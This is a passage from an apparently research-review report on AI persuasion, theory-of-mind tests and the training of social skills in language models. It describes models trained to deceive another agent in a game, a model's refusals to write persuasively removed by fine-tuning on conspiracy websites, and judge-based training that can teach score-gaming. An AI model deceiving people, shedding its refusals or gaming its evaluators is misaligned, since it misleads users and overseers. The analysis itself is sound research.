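| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Selection and preparation clearly helped people persuade, since the debaters' effect was almost twice that of ordinary workers. The AI systems were still more persuasive than every human group. They led the debaters by 4.6 points in the first three experiments combined, and by 6.0 points counting only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment.

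Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, because an average could hide a few people who were more persuasive than the AI. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 below the AI average. The method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, because a score based on about 20 conversations is noisy. Without that correction, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average on a lenient test, but chance alone would produce about 16.

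During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them, saw how the researchers had prompted it, and could look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

The AI lead also depended on participants' initial opinions. It was 8.7 points among people with fairly unfavourable opinions (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 points among those at the 75th percentile. A study in which more participants started with unfavourable opinions could therefore find a larger lead with the same models.

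### Older and newer models in the same paper

The six AI systems in these experiments include ChatGPT-4o, first released in 2024, and several models from 2026, so they seem to allow a direct comparison between generations. Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newer models, as consistently the best performer. Claude models also ranked high in the advertisement study.

The oldest and newest models were probably never tested in the same experiment, though. The follow-up survey dates most conversations in the first two experiments to around November 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The third experiment took place around April 2026 and used three models. If those were the three newest (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20), any comparison between them and ChatGPT-4o would involve different experiments with different participants.

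The overall averages show no jump from the older models to the newer ones. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points. Across the first three, the average was about 12.9 points, calculated by adding each human group's effect to the AI systems' lead over that group. The third experiment's average was therefore probably lower, but the two figures come from slightly different analyses, and the researchers found no meaningful differences between the experiments.

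Every model in the first three experiments also received the information prompt. If this prompt makes GPT-5.4 less persuasive, as it did GPT-5, the average for the newer models would be too low. The evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually persuasive is therefore stronger than the evidence that newer models in general have surpassed those of 2025.

### Length and speed

In the first experiment, the AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and started answering in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI systems to an average of 92 seconds per reply and prompted them to write about 51 words.

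Simply asking for 51 words didn't work, because some models kept writing more and others less. The researchers instead adjusted the requested length each day to bring the overall average back to the debaters' level:

new target = (debaters' average − p × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − p)

p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. Suppose the debaters' average is 54 words, and a model has averaged 60 words after half of its conversations. The new target is (54 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 48 words, which makes up for the earlier excess.

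With these limits, the models' estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Much of their lead over experts therefore came from how much they could write in the time available.

The models still had an advantage over ordinary people. Subtracting the 4.2 points lost to the limits from the AI average of 13.9 leaves about 9.7 points, roughly twice the 4.7 achieved by ordinary online workers. At the same length and speed, the models were about as persuasive as coached champions.

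The limits changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Waiting a minute and a half may make a conversation duller, and participants did enjoy the slower, shorter conversations less and felt less understood. But their ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell almost twice as much, which suggests that the lost information mattered more than the lost enjoyment.

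The human persuaders also could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for the other person's reply. The researchers banned pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, but a real campaign worker could answer a familiar objection with a ready-made paragraph. People might close part of the gap this way without becoming better at arguing.

### Is it the number of facts?

As in the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues point to the number of facts. They think that producing more text makes the models more persuasive mainly because it lets them include more facts. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant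 difference in persuasive effect between AI systems and people.

Comparing the restricted AI systems with the coached debaters makes the number of claims look less decisive. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The restricted AI systems made more than twice as many and did no better. Either each fact the debaters used was more persuasive, or something else in their messages made up the difference. The 89% figure also comes from a small number of group averages, in which length, speed and the identity of the persuader all changed along with the number of claims.

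The result also means that some of the shift over time from a tie to a clear AI lead may come from researchers choosing a format in which fast writing helps. GPT-3 could already write far faster than a person, but speed gives no advantage when participants read one finished message, as they did in most of the comparisons in the meta-analysis.

But speed can't explain the whole lead. A model also needs enough relevant points to fill 294 words in each reply, and a weak model writing at the same speed would mostly repeat itself. How many relevant facts a model knows probably depends on pre-training, while post-training and prompts influence how many of them it uses. The experiments with human experts did not vary any of these separately, so we can't tell from them how much of the lead comes from compute and how much from training method.

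Greater output may also help only up to a point, because participants have to read the replies. A model that already writes faster than anyone can read gains nothing from writing faster. Further improvement would then have to come from better-chosen facts or better arguments.

### Donations

The fourth experiment used real money, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told the model to explain what individual donations achieve.

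Compared with a control group, the model raised donations by an average of 17.2 pence and the canvassers raised them by 6.4 pence. The difference is 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, so the model was clearly more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the model as nearly three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain because the interval for the canvassers' effect is about zero to 12.8 pence. If their true effect were at the upper end, the model would be less than twice as effective.

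Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also a much smaller decision than setting up a monthly donation. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they can use their voice and appearance and people find it harder to walk away. The experiment shows that the model was better at raising small sums by text.

The opinion changes also shrank substantially over time, whether a person or an AI system had caused them. The researchers measured opinions again in September 2026, about ten months after most conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the last two. When participants then received another £1 to divide, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. Participants in all four experiments were paid to take part. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the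 AI persuasion?*, both doubt that the models' lead carries over to everyday life.

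## Has reasoning about other people's minds improved with size and with reasoning training?

Larger models do better on tests of theory of mind, but part of the gain comes from a learned tendency to answer as if the person in the story were mistaken. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, has raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others. None of the studies below is as large as the big experiments on persuasion. Most use short written stories, and very few test whether a model can act on what it infers about someone.

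### The false-belief test and its control

The question about Anna's keys in the first section is a false-belief test. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a similar story about a boy whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out. To pass, a child has to distinguish where the chocolate is from where the boy believes it is. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the cupboard where the boy had left the chocolate, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds.

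A single false-belief story proves little, because a child or a model that always names the first location would pass. Researchers therefore add a true-belief control. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) gives an example in which Ed puts his keys in the hall and Seana moves them to the study. In the false-belief version, Ed doesn't see her move them, so he should think they are in the hall. In the control, he watches her, so he should think they are in the study. The two stories are almost identical, and a child or a model has to keep track of what Ed saw to reliably get both right.

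The model completes a sentence about Ed. One form, "Ed thinks the keys are in the", mentions his belief, while the other, "Ed goes to get the keys from the", only implies it. The researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to "hall" and "study" and count the more probable word as its answer, so guessing scores 50%. They also vary which location comes first and which comes last, in case the model is biased toward one position. The full test has 12 stories in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 items.

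### The early dispute

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues doubted that making models larger would be enough to give them social intelligence. In a paper released in 2023 and published in 2024, Michal Kosinski reported steep gains on false-belief tests from one version of GPT to the next, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously. Tomer Ullman responded in 2023 by altering the test stories slightly, for example by making a container transparent so that the character could see inside. GPT-3, which had passed the original stories, failed the altered ones.

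Both results can be correct, because newer models may well have improved on the standard stories without learning to handle stories that only look like them. But successive GPT models differed in more than size, so comparing them could not show what caused the improvement. Outsiders also could not check whether the test stories were in the training text. More recent studies have therefore used open models.

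### Size raises one score and lowers the other

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models with between 270 million and 70 billion parameters. They estimate that each additional billion parameters raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.05, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.07. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. With 10 billion more parameters, the odds are therefore multiplied by

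e^(0.05 × 10) = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65

A model that was right half the time would then be right 62% of the time, and one that was right 80% of the time would reach 87%. This estimate is for a fixed number of added parameters, whereas earlier sections give gains per tenfold increase. If it held at every size, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters would multiply the odds of a right answer by about 1.6, and going from 10 to 70 billion would multiply them by about 20. The second figure seems too large, so the estimate is a poor basis for predicting how much better a far larger model would do.

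The effect of size also depends on the kind of story. In a statistical model that allows for this, the main coefficient usually describes one reference condition, here probably the false-belief stories. Larger AI models did much better on those but worse on the true-belief controls. Young children, by contrast, find false beliefs harder. Adults find the controls slightly harder, but the difference is much smaller than in the AI models.

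The OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, show how this happens. The table gives their accuracy at the end of pre-training. The last column is the share of false-belief stories in which the model names the first location, minus the share of control stories in which it does so. This difference would be 100 points for a perfect model and zero for one that ignored what the character saw.

| Model | Wording | False-belief stories correct | True-belief stories correct | Difference (points) |
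|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | "thinks" | 29% | 75% | 4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | "thinks" | 56% | 69% | 25 |
| OLMo 2 13B | "thinks" | 94% | 19% | 13 |
| OLMo 2 32B | "thinks" | 98% | 35% | 33 |
| OLMo 2 1B | "goes to get" | 25% | 77% | 2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | "goes to get" | 4% | 100% | 4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | "goes to get" | 54% | 90% | 44 |
| OLMo 2 32B | "goes to get" | 83% | 75% | 58 |

When the stories end in "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gets 94% of the false-belief ones right. But it also names the first location in 81% of the controls, where that answer is wrong because the character has watched the object move. The model has mostly learned to name the first location when a story of this kind ends this way. If larger models were only getting better at tracking what people know, their accuracy should rise on both the false-belief stories and the controls.

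The last column suggests that size also brings some real improvement. With "goes to get", the difference rises from 2 points in the smallest model to 58 in the largest. With "thinks", it rises less, and unevenly. Larger models seem to take more account of what the character saw, but they also seem more inclined to assume that the character is wrong. Both changes would raise scores on a test with only false-belief stories.

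### The word "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace the habit to how people use the verb "think". Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "Alex thinks that Bo went" suggests that Bo may not have gone. A model trained on a lot of such text could learn to associate "thinks" with a mismatch between belief and reality, which helps in a false-belief story but hurts in the control.

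To test this explanation, they changed the internal activity of a post-trained version of OLMo 2 7B. Using 11 of the 12 stories, they measured how the model's activity differed between matching questions with and without "thinks". They then added this difference to the model's activity while it answered a "goes to get" question about the remaining story. Accuracy rose on the false-belief version and fell on the control, as expected if the explanation is right. Subtracting the difference while the model answered "thinks" questions in the controls improved accuracy. Adding it for false-belief questions that already contained "thinks" made the answers slightly worse, so the procedure may also disturb the model in other ways. The test covers only two wordings, and verbs such as "believes" or "assumes" might have a different effect.

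The researchers found none of the 192 items in OLMo 2's training data, so the model can't have memorised the answers, though it may have read many stories with the same plot. Its performance did not improve steadily with more training text. The 7-billion-parameter model scored above 80% on a grammar test within the first 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion to do better than chance on the belief stories. Its accuracy on false-belief stories kept fluctuating and got worse as training continued.

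### The study of 41 open models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 192 items to a larger set of 41 models from five families. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a standard error of 2 points. Neither the number of training tokens nor instruction tuning, a form of post-training, had a significant effect. However, models in a family usually share much of their training, so it is hard to separate the effect of the amount of text from the effects of other differences between families.

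The average model was right 56.4% of the time and the best 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for 613 people who took the same test. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object move. Completing a sentence might put models trained to answer questions at a disadvantage, so Trott and colleagues also gave them the items as questions. This raised their average accuracy by about 3 points but didn't improve the best models' accuracy.

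At 8 points per tenfold increase in size, a model ten times as large as the best one would match people, but the trend already shows signs of being less regular than that. The best model, OLMo 2 13B, beat the 32-billion-parameter version, and Llama 3 70B, the best of the 70-billion-parameter models tested separately, reached 73.4%. These models differ in training, so the results do not show that size has stopped helping, but they give little support for a steady rise to the human level.

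The scores also depend on how researchers obtain them. OLMo 2 13B averages 64% across its four results in the table above, about 10 points lower than in the study of 41 models, which used the same items. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the model at the end of pre-training, before a later stage of training on selected data, and calculated the probability of each location somewhat differently. The gap is larger than the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in parameters.

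Trott and colleagues also asked how much of people's performance a learner could pick up from text alone. People, like the models, more often named the first location when the sentence contained "thinks". The effect in people was near the middle of the models' range, which suggests that exposure to language could be enough to produce it. Whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers much more than any model's. These models had not learned from text to use that information as well as people do, even though they were trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. The main comparison includes no leading commercial models, and newer systems might do better.

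### Reasoning models on three tests

Reasoning training could correct the habit, because a model that writes out who saw what might notice that Ed was watching. Kouwenhoven and colleagues included a few reasoning versions of open models and found that they were more accurate overall but also more dependent on wording. The training helped most with false-belief stories containing "thinks". On the true-belief controls and on false-belief stories with "goes to get", the estimated losses were large enough to cancel the gain. But the test takes the model's answer from the next word, so the models could not write out any reasoning. The results therefore show how the training changed the models' immediate answers, and provide little evidence about how models answer when they can reason first.

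Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, let the models reason. They compared five reasoning models with four others on three multiple-choice tests:

- HiToM has stories in which some characters deceive others. It goes up to fourth-order beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks Dan believes.
- ToMATO has conversations between role-playing language models, and its questions go up to second-order beliefs.
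- ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states, including desires, emotions and intentions.

The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the reasoning model scored. The Qwen3 comparisons are the cleanest because both versions use the same parameters and differ only in whether reasoning is turned on.

| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 with GPT-4o | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
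| o4-mini with GPT-4o | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on or off | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on or off | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |

Reasoning helped in every comparison on ToMBench and in none on ToMATO. On HiToM, it helped in some comparisons and hurt in others, and the effects were larger. It would be hard to predict from these results whether reasoning will help on a new test.

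Size had a more consistent effect. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version on all three tests, with reasoning on or off. Without reasoning, the larger model led by about 3 points on HiToM and ToMATO and by 8 points on ToMBench. Turning on reasoning in the smaller model added 5.5 points on ToMBench. If scores rise in line with the logarithm of model size, this is equivalent to multiplying the number of parameters by

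4^(5.5 ÷ 8.0) ≈ 2.6

On ToMATO, reasoning lowered the score, so there is no such equivalent. The ToMBench estimate is rough because it rests on just two models. Where reasoning helped the small model, a fourfold increase in parameters helped more.

### When longer reasoning goes wrong

Gong and colleagues think that reasoning models often do badly on these tests because they reason for too long. The HiToM score of OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. The setting made little difference on the other two tests.

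Stopping Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and making it answer also raised its HiToM score to 70.6%, compared with 48.1% when it could reason freely and 55.8% without reasoning. In another experiment, the reasoning ended once the word "wait" had appeared too often, because these models tend to write it before they recheck or change approach. A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 57.1% to 70.1%.

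A limit on reply length may explain part of this. Wherever the settings allowed it, Gong and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so some of them may be replies that were cut off before the model gave an answer. This would also explain why forcing an earlier answer helped so much, and perhaps why o3 did worse when it reasoned more. Raising the limit and counting the unfinished replies would test this explanation.

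The limit is a less convincing explanation for the ToMATO results, where DeepSeek-R1's errors were less concentrated at one length but the reasoning models still did slightly worse in all five comparisons. A model may also abandon a correct initial answer as it reasons. In mathematics, it can often check an intermediate step, but a story may contain nothing that settles whether a character was joking.

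The answer options also affected the results. In one HiToM question, the model had to choose from 15 containers. When Gong and colleagues removed the options and asked for the answer directly, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's score with reasoning rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. They found that the reasoning models often tried to justify each option instead of working out the answer from the story. Going through 15 options also takes many tokens, so the length limit may also partly explain this result.

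A moderate amount of reasoning seems to help. On HiToM, asking models without reasoning training to work step by step raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 52.5% to 64.7%. The true gains are probably smaller, because both models scored a few points above those starting figures in the main comparison, which also didn't use such a prompt.

The two modes also solve some different questions. Qwen3-32B answered 58 of the fourth-order questions correctly in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without it. Choosing the better mode for each question would raise its total from 107 with reasoning to 146, but that would require a way to predict which mode to use.

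### Altered stories

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, came to a more favourable view of reasoning. They tested Claude with its reasoning on and off, along with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Grok-3-mini. On the standard false-belief stories, every model had a perfect score except Grok-3-mini, which made a mistake on a second-order story. Claude scored perfectly in both modes, so these stories could not show whether reasoning helped.

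Fourteen new items based on Ullman's alterations were harder. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the box. It could solve the problem, but its first answer followed the familiar story in which a label misleads someone.

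Claude's average score on these items was 71% with reasoning and 50% without it. de Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at using abilities they already have. This evidence is weak, because the difference comes from half marks on six of the 14 items. The scoring also differed between the two modes. The researchers graded the reasoning along with the answer when reasoning was on, but asked a follow-up question and graded the explanation when it was off.

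Reasoning did not help Claude with four of the altered items. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase while Adu is away. Adu should see the flower as soon as he returns. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. All the other models also got this item wrong. On two items with transparent containers, GPT-5 earned half the marks and the other models earned none.

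De Haan and colleagues suggest that these items are hard because they require picturing the scene, and they don't think that matching a familiar story explains the results as a whole. But the errors resemble those in the true-belief controls, where the character also knows the facts and the model answers as if he didn't. Matching a familiar story would produce both kinds of error. The two explanations could both be right, since a model that can't easily picture the flower on the suitcase has less information to correct the familiar story with.

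### More reasoning and the true-belief control

Results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, reprinted by de Haan and colleagues, allow a better test of whether reasoning corrects the habit. They include tests of two OpenAI models at three levels of reasoning effort on reworded stories in which objects move. The last column is calculated as in the OLMo 2 table, assuming that the models always name one of the two locations.

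| Model | Effort | False-belief stories correct | True-belief stories correct | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No reasoning mode | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19.0 |
| o3-mini | Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 28.0 |
| o3-mini | Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 29.0 |
| o3-mini | High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28.0 |
| o1 | Low | 98.5% | 37.0% | 35.5 |
| o1 | Medium | 96.0% | 45.5% | 41.5 |
| o1 | High | 97.0% | 49.0% | 46.0 |

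With more reasoning effort, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on the false-belief stories and fell by the same amount on the true-belief controls, a fall that Kim and colleagues noted. The model answered that the character was wrong more often in the false-belief stories than in the controls, and this difference stayed at about 28 points. The additional reasoning seems to have made the model more likely to give that answer, but no better at telling when it was correct.

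High reasoning effort did help o1. Its score on the control stories, in which the character knew the facts, rose from 37% to 49%, while its score on the false-belief stories stayed near the maximum. Inference compute can therefore improve this kind of reasoning, but its effect depends on the model.

On another test, FANToM, a model gets credit only if it answers every question about a conversation correctly. GPT-4o did so for 11.1% of the conversations, while o1 at high effort and DeepSeek-R1 both reached 37.9%. This fits the view that reasoning makes models more consistent, but reasoning training does not guarantee it, since o3-mini reached only 1.9% even at high effort.

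### Do the two studies conflict?

The results of the two 2026 studies are mostly compatible, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions. DeepSeek-R1 is the only model that both groups tested themselves, and de Haan and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. Their evidence that reasoning helps comes mainly from Claude, which Gong and colleagues did not test.

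The tests also make different demands. De Haan and colleagues used short stories, gave credit for good explanations and looked for wording that would mislead a model. Gong and colleagues used long chains of beliefs and many answer options, and limited the length of replies. Reasoning can help a model notice that Jake labelled the box himself, but it can still fail when the model has to compare 15 containers within 2,048 tokens.

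Gong and colleagues think the failures show that social reasoning needs abilities that current reasoning methods do not provide, whereas De Haan and colleagues think the models mostly have the ability and need to apply it more reliably. The large gain from stopping Qwen3-8B early favours the second view, because the model's parameters and training had not changed. The items that every model failed fit the first view better.

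Both studies are also somewhat out of date. The newest OpenAI model in either is GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and later models may be better at adjusting how long they reason.

### From answering to acting

A model that correctly answers that Ed doesn't know where the keys are might still fail to tell him. *SimpleToM*, a test by Yuling Gu and colleagues, focuses on this gap between stating what someone believes and using that information to act. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt. A model can answer a single question about a story without doing any of these things.

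*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested 11 open models that process both images and text, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on 200 games each. In each game, two agents share a virtual room with two similar boxes, one of which contains a reward. The first agent knows which box has the reward and has to guide or mislead the second. It can move, turn its gaze and change its facial expression, and the two can talk in three of the ten rounds. At the end, the box closer to the second agent's path opens.

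The study also varied whether the first agent had to consider the other agent's beliefs. An agent that wants the reward and ignores what the other can infer will walk straight to the right box and reveal where the reward is. One that considers the other's beliefs should lead it to the empty box. Instructing the models to consider the other agent's beliefs did not reliably change their behaviour in the intended direction.

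Most models failed at the first step, giving no clear signal with their movements and gaze. InternVL3.5 14B clearly signaled the right box when it was supposed to help, but the second agent's choice was almost unrelated to those signals.

Larger models did not consistently do better. In two families, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the 8-billion-parameter models were more biased toward one fixed box than the 4-billion-parameter ones. A model with this bias can succeed when the reward happens to be in that box, so success in the game does not always mean that the model understood the other agent.

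PCM-LLM, a system with a separate component for representing beliefs, succeeded in every condition. When it played the competitive game without considering the second agent's beliefs, that agent followed its signals almost perfectly, with a score of 0.90 on a scale from −1 to 1. When PCM-LLM tried to deceive, the score was −0.44, meaning the second agent tended to choose against its signals. Yan and colleagues conclude that a direct link between beliefs and actions may be enough to solve the task. PCM-LLM was built around such a link, so its success is better evidence that the game can be won than that other models need the same design.

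Training two InternVL models to copy PCM-LLM's individual moves raised the 8-billion-parameter version's success score from about 0.4 to 0.7 when it had to deceive, but made both versions worse at cooperating. Their signals did not become more coherent. The researchers suggest rewarding the outcome of the whole game instead, because a single move shows little of the strategy behind it.

These failures may have causes other than poor use of beliefs. InternVL3.5 8B gave clearer signals in the cooperative games when it had no visual input, so part of its problem was handling images. The main measures cover signals and choices, not whether a model could correctly state what its partner believed. The study included no human players for comparison and no leading commercial models.

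### Negotiation and strategic games

Negotiation also requires acting on beliefs about another person, such as basing an offer on a guess at the lowest price they would accept. Some tests, such as *NegotiationToM*, use questions about beliefs, desires and intentions in bargaining conversations. But to get a good deal, a negotiator has to decide what to reveal and when to stop making concessions, as well as judge what a buyer wants.

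In 2022, researchers at Meta reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can later break them. Their system combined language models with a separate method for strategic reasoning. Like PCM-LLM, it shows that adding a component for planning or modelling others can work, but neither result measures what a larger language model would achieve by itself.

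The role-play and manipulation tests from the section on measurement do not show whether size or reasoning training improved this skill in current models either, because the models tested differ in data and training as well as in size. The manipulation rankings also changed from one setting to the next, so a gain from size or reasoning in one strategic game may not carry over to another. Similarly, reasoning raised scores on ToMBench but lowered them on ToMATO.

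## What data do social skills need, and how are they trained without checkable answers?

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers quickly. They have no such check for comforting someone or changing their mind, because success depends on how that person responds. Developers must therefore collect people's responses or find a substitute. Training on substitutes has produced large gains, but mostly on scores assigned by other models. Only some studies tested the gains with people, and the results were mixed.

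### What real responses cost

The persuasion reward model from the 2025 UK experiments, which made open models clearly more persuasive with real people, learned from 56,283 conversations. At about nine minutes each, the average in that research, they add up to

56,283 × 9 ÷ 60 ≈ 8,400 hours

That is more than four years of full-time work for one person, not counting the time spent on surveys. At a hypothetical £10 an hour, it would cost about £84,000. A large company can easily afford this once, but it would need new conversations for each skill and language. It might also need them for each new model, because a reward model may misjudge replies unlike those it was trained on.

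People's responses are also noisy. Suppose that opinion changes vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a new style of reply adds 2 points on average. A common rule for the number of people needed in each group to detect such a difference reliably is

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)² = 16 × (20 ÷ 2)² = 1,600

Comparing two styles would therefore take 3,200 conversations, or 480 hours. A program that checks mathematics answers can compare two methods in minutes.

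Even a clear result doesn't show which reply caused it. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sotopia-RL* that a correct solution in mathematics usually requires correct steps, whereas a misleading claim in a negotiation may help someone get a better deal. Other replies build trust without bringing the goal closer. Researchers also can't return a person to the middle of a conversation to try a different reply.

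### Recorded arguments

The cheapest substitute for checkable answers is a record of existing conversations. Google, for example, trained its chatbot Meena on social media conversations. Such records show how people talk, but seldom whether a reply achieved anything.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used records that include results. Anthropic had published a collection of arguments together with readers' agreement before and after reading them. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

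1. They fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites. The model still refused some requests to write persuasively, even though its creator had modified it to refuse less, and this stage made it comply.
2. They fine-tuned it on claims and arguments from Anthropic's collection.
3. They used preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Here, each pair consisted of two arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' opinions more.

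The researchers then tested the texts on 835 US adults. Each person read about ten political issues, and everyone except the control group received texts personalised to their background and values.

| Source of the text | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral text (control group) | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |
| Llama after stage 1 | 0.103 |
| Llama after stage 2 | 0.178 |
| Llama after stage 3 | 0.185 |

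Fine-tuning on arguments added 0.30 standard deviations, a gain confirmed with real people. Preference optimisation added 0.03, which was not statistically significant. With about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so a useful gain is still possible. Preference optimisation also reused the fine-tuning data, which left the model less to learn.

In the UK experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations added little, and choosing replies with a reward model added a lot. The models' starting points may explain part of the difference. Dalmiere and colleagues began the second stage with a model that had just learned to write like conspiracy websites, so training on arguments may mainly have taught it to write normally again. No group read texts from the original Llama, so we don't know whether the full training made the model more persuasive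 than it was at the start.

The GPT-4 result is also a reason for caution. GPT-4 Turbo clearly changed opinions in the earlier single-message experiments, but in this study GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text. A supplementary analysis is inconsistent with the almost identical averages in the table, because it puts GPT-4 well ahead of the neutral text at low, medium and high initial agreement. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study.

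### Self-play with a judge

A recorded conversation doesn't show how the other person would have responded to a different reply. In self-play, a model talks with a copy of itself, so developers can generate as many new conversations as they can afford. Developers still need a way to tell which conversations went well.

*SOTOPIA-π* used a judge model, GPT-4, for this. The model being trained first learned to imitate conversations between stronger models playing the SOTOPIA characters. It then produced its own conversations and trained further on the ones GPT-4 rated highest.

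Yu and colleagues repeated this procedure with Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on SOTOPIA's hardest tasks. The model's goal score was 6.76 out of 10 after imitation alone, and further training on its own best conversations raised it only to 6.84. On the full set of tasks, this further training lowered the score from 7.80 to 7.36. Even if the score had risen, people would have needed to check the result, because such training can teach a model to get higher scores from its judge without improving its social skills.

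### Giving each reply its own reward

Sotopia-RL tries to work out which replies contributed to the result. GPT-4o reads the whole conversation and gives each reply a number from 0 to 1 for how much it helped. The reward is then

reward = score for the whole conversation × contribution of the reply

A reply with a contribution of 0.5 gets a reward of 4.5 in a conversation that scored 9 out of 10, and a reward of 2 in one that scored 4. GPT-4o does this separately for reaching the goal, building the relationship and gaining knowledge, and the researchers put the three on a common scale and average them.

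These rewards are available only after the conversation ends, but training needs a score for each new reply immediately. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict the reward from the conversation so far. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate conversations between GPT models, then used reinforcement learning with this reward model.

How the researchers divided the reward among replies made a large difference. When every reply received the score of the whole conversation, the goal score on the hardest tasks fell to 5.61, below the 6.76 from imitation alone. Rewarding each reply for its contribution to the goal gave 7.21, and also rewarding its contribution to the relationship and to knowledge gave 7.81. When GPT-4o had to label each reply without seeing what came next, rather than with the whole conversation available, the trained model scored only 6.69.

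Yu and colleagues also asked people to rate the conversations:

| Training | GPT-4o's rating | People's rating |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Reward for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human graders also found an improvement over SOTOPIA-π, but they put it at 0.48 points, half of the 0.97 in GPT-4o's grades. They put the benefit of adding relationship and knowledge at only 0.09 points, compared with 0.60 in GPT-4o's grades. They graded only conversations between models, so the table doesn't show how well the trained model would do when talking with a person.

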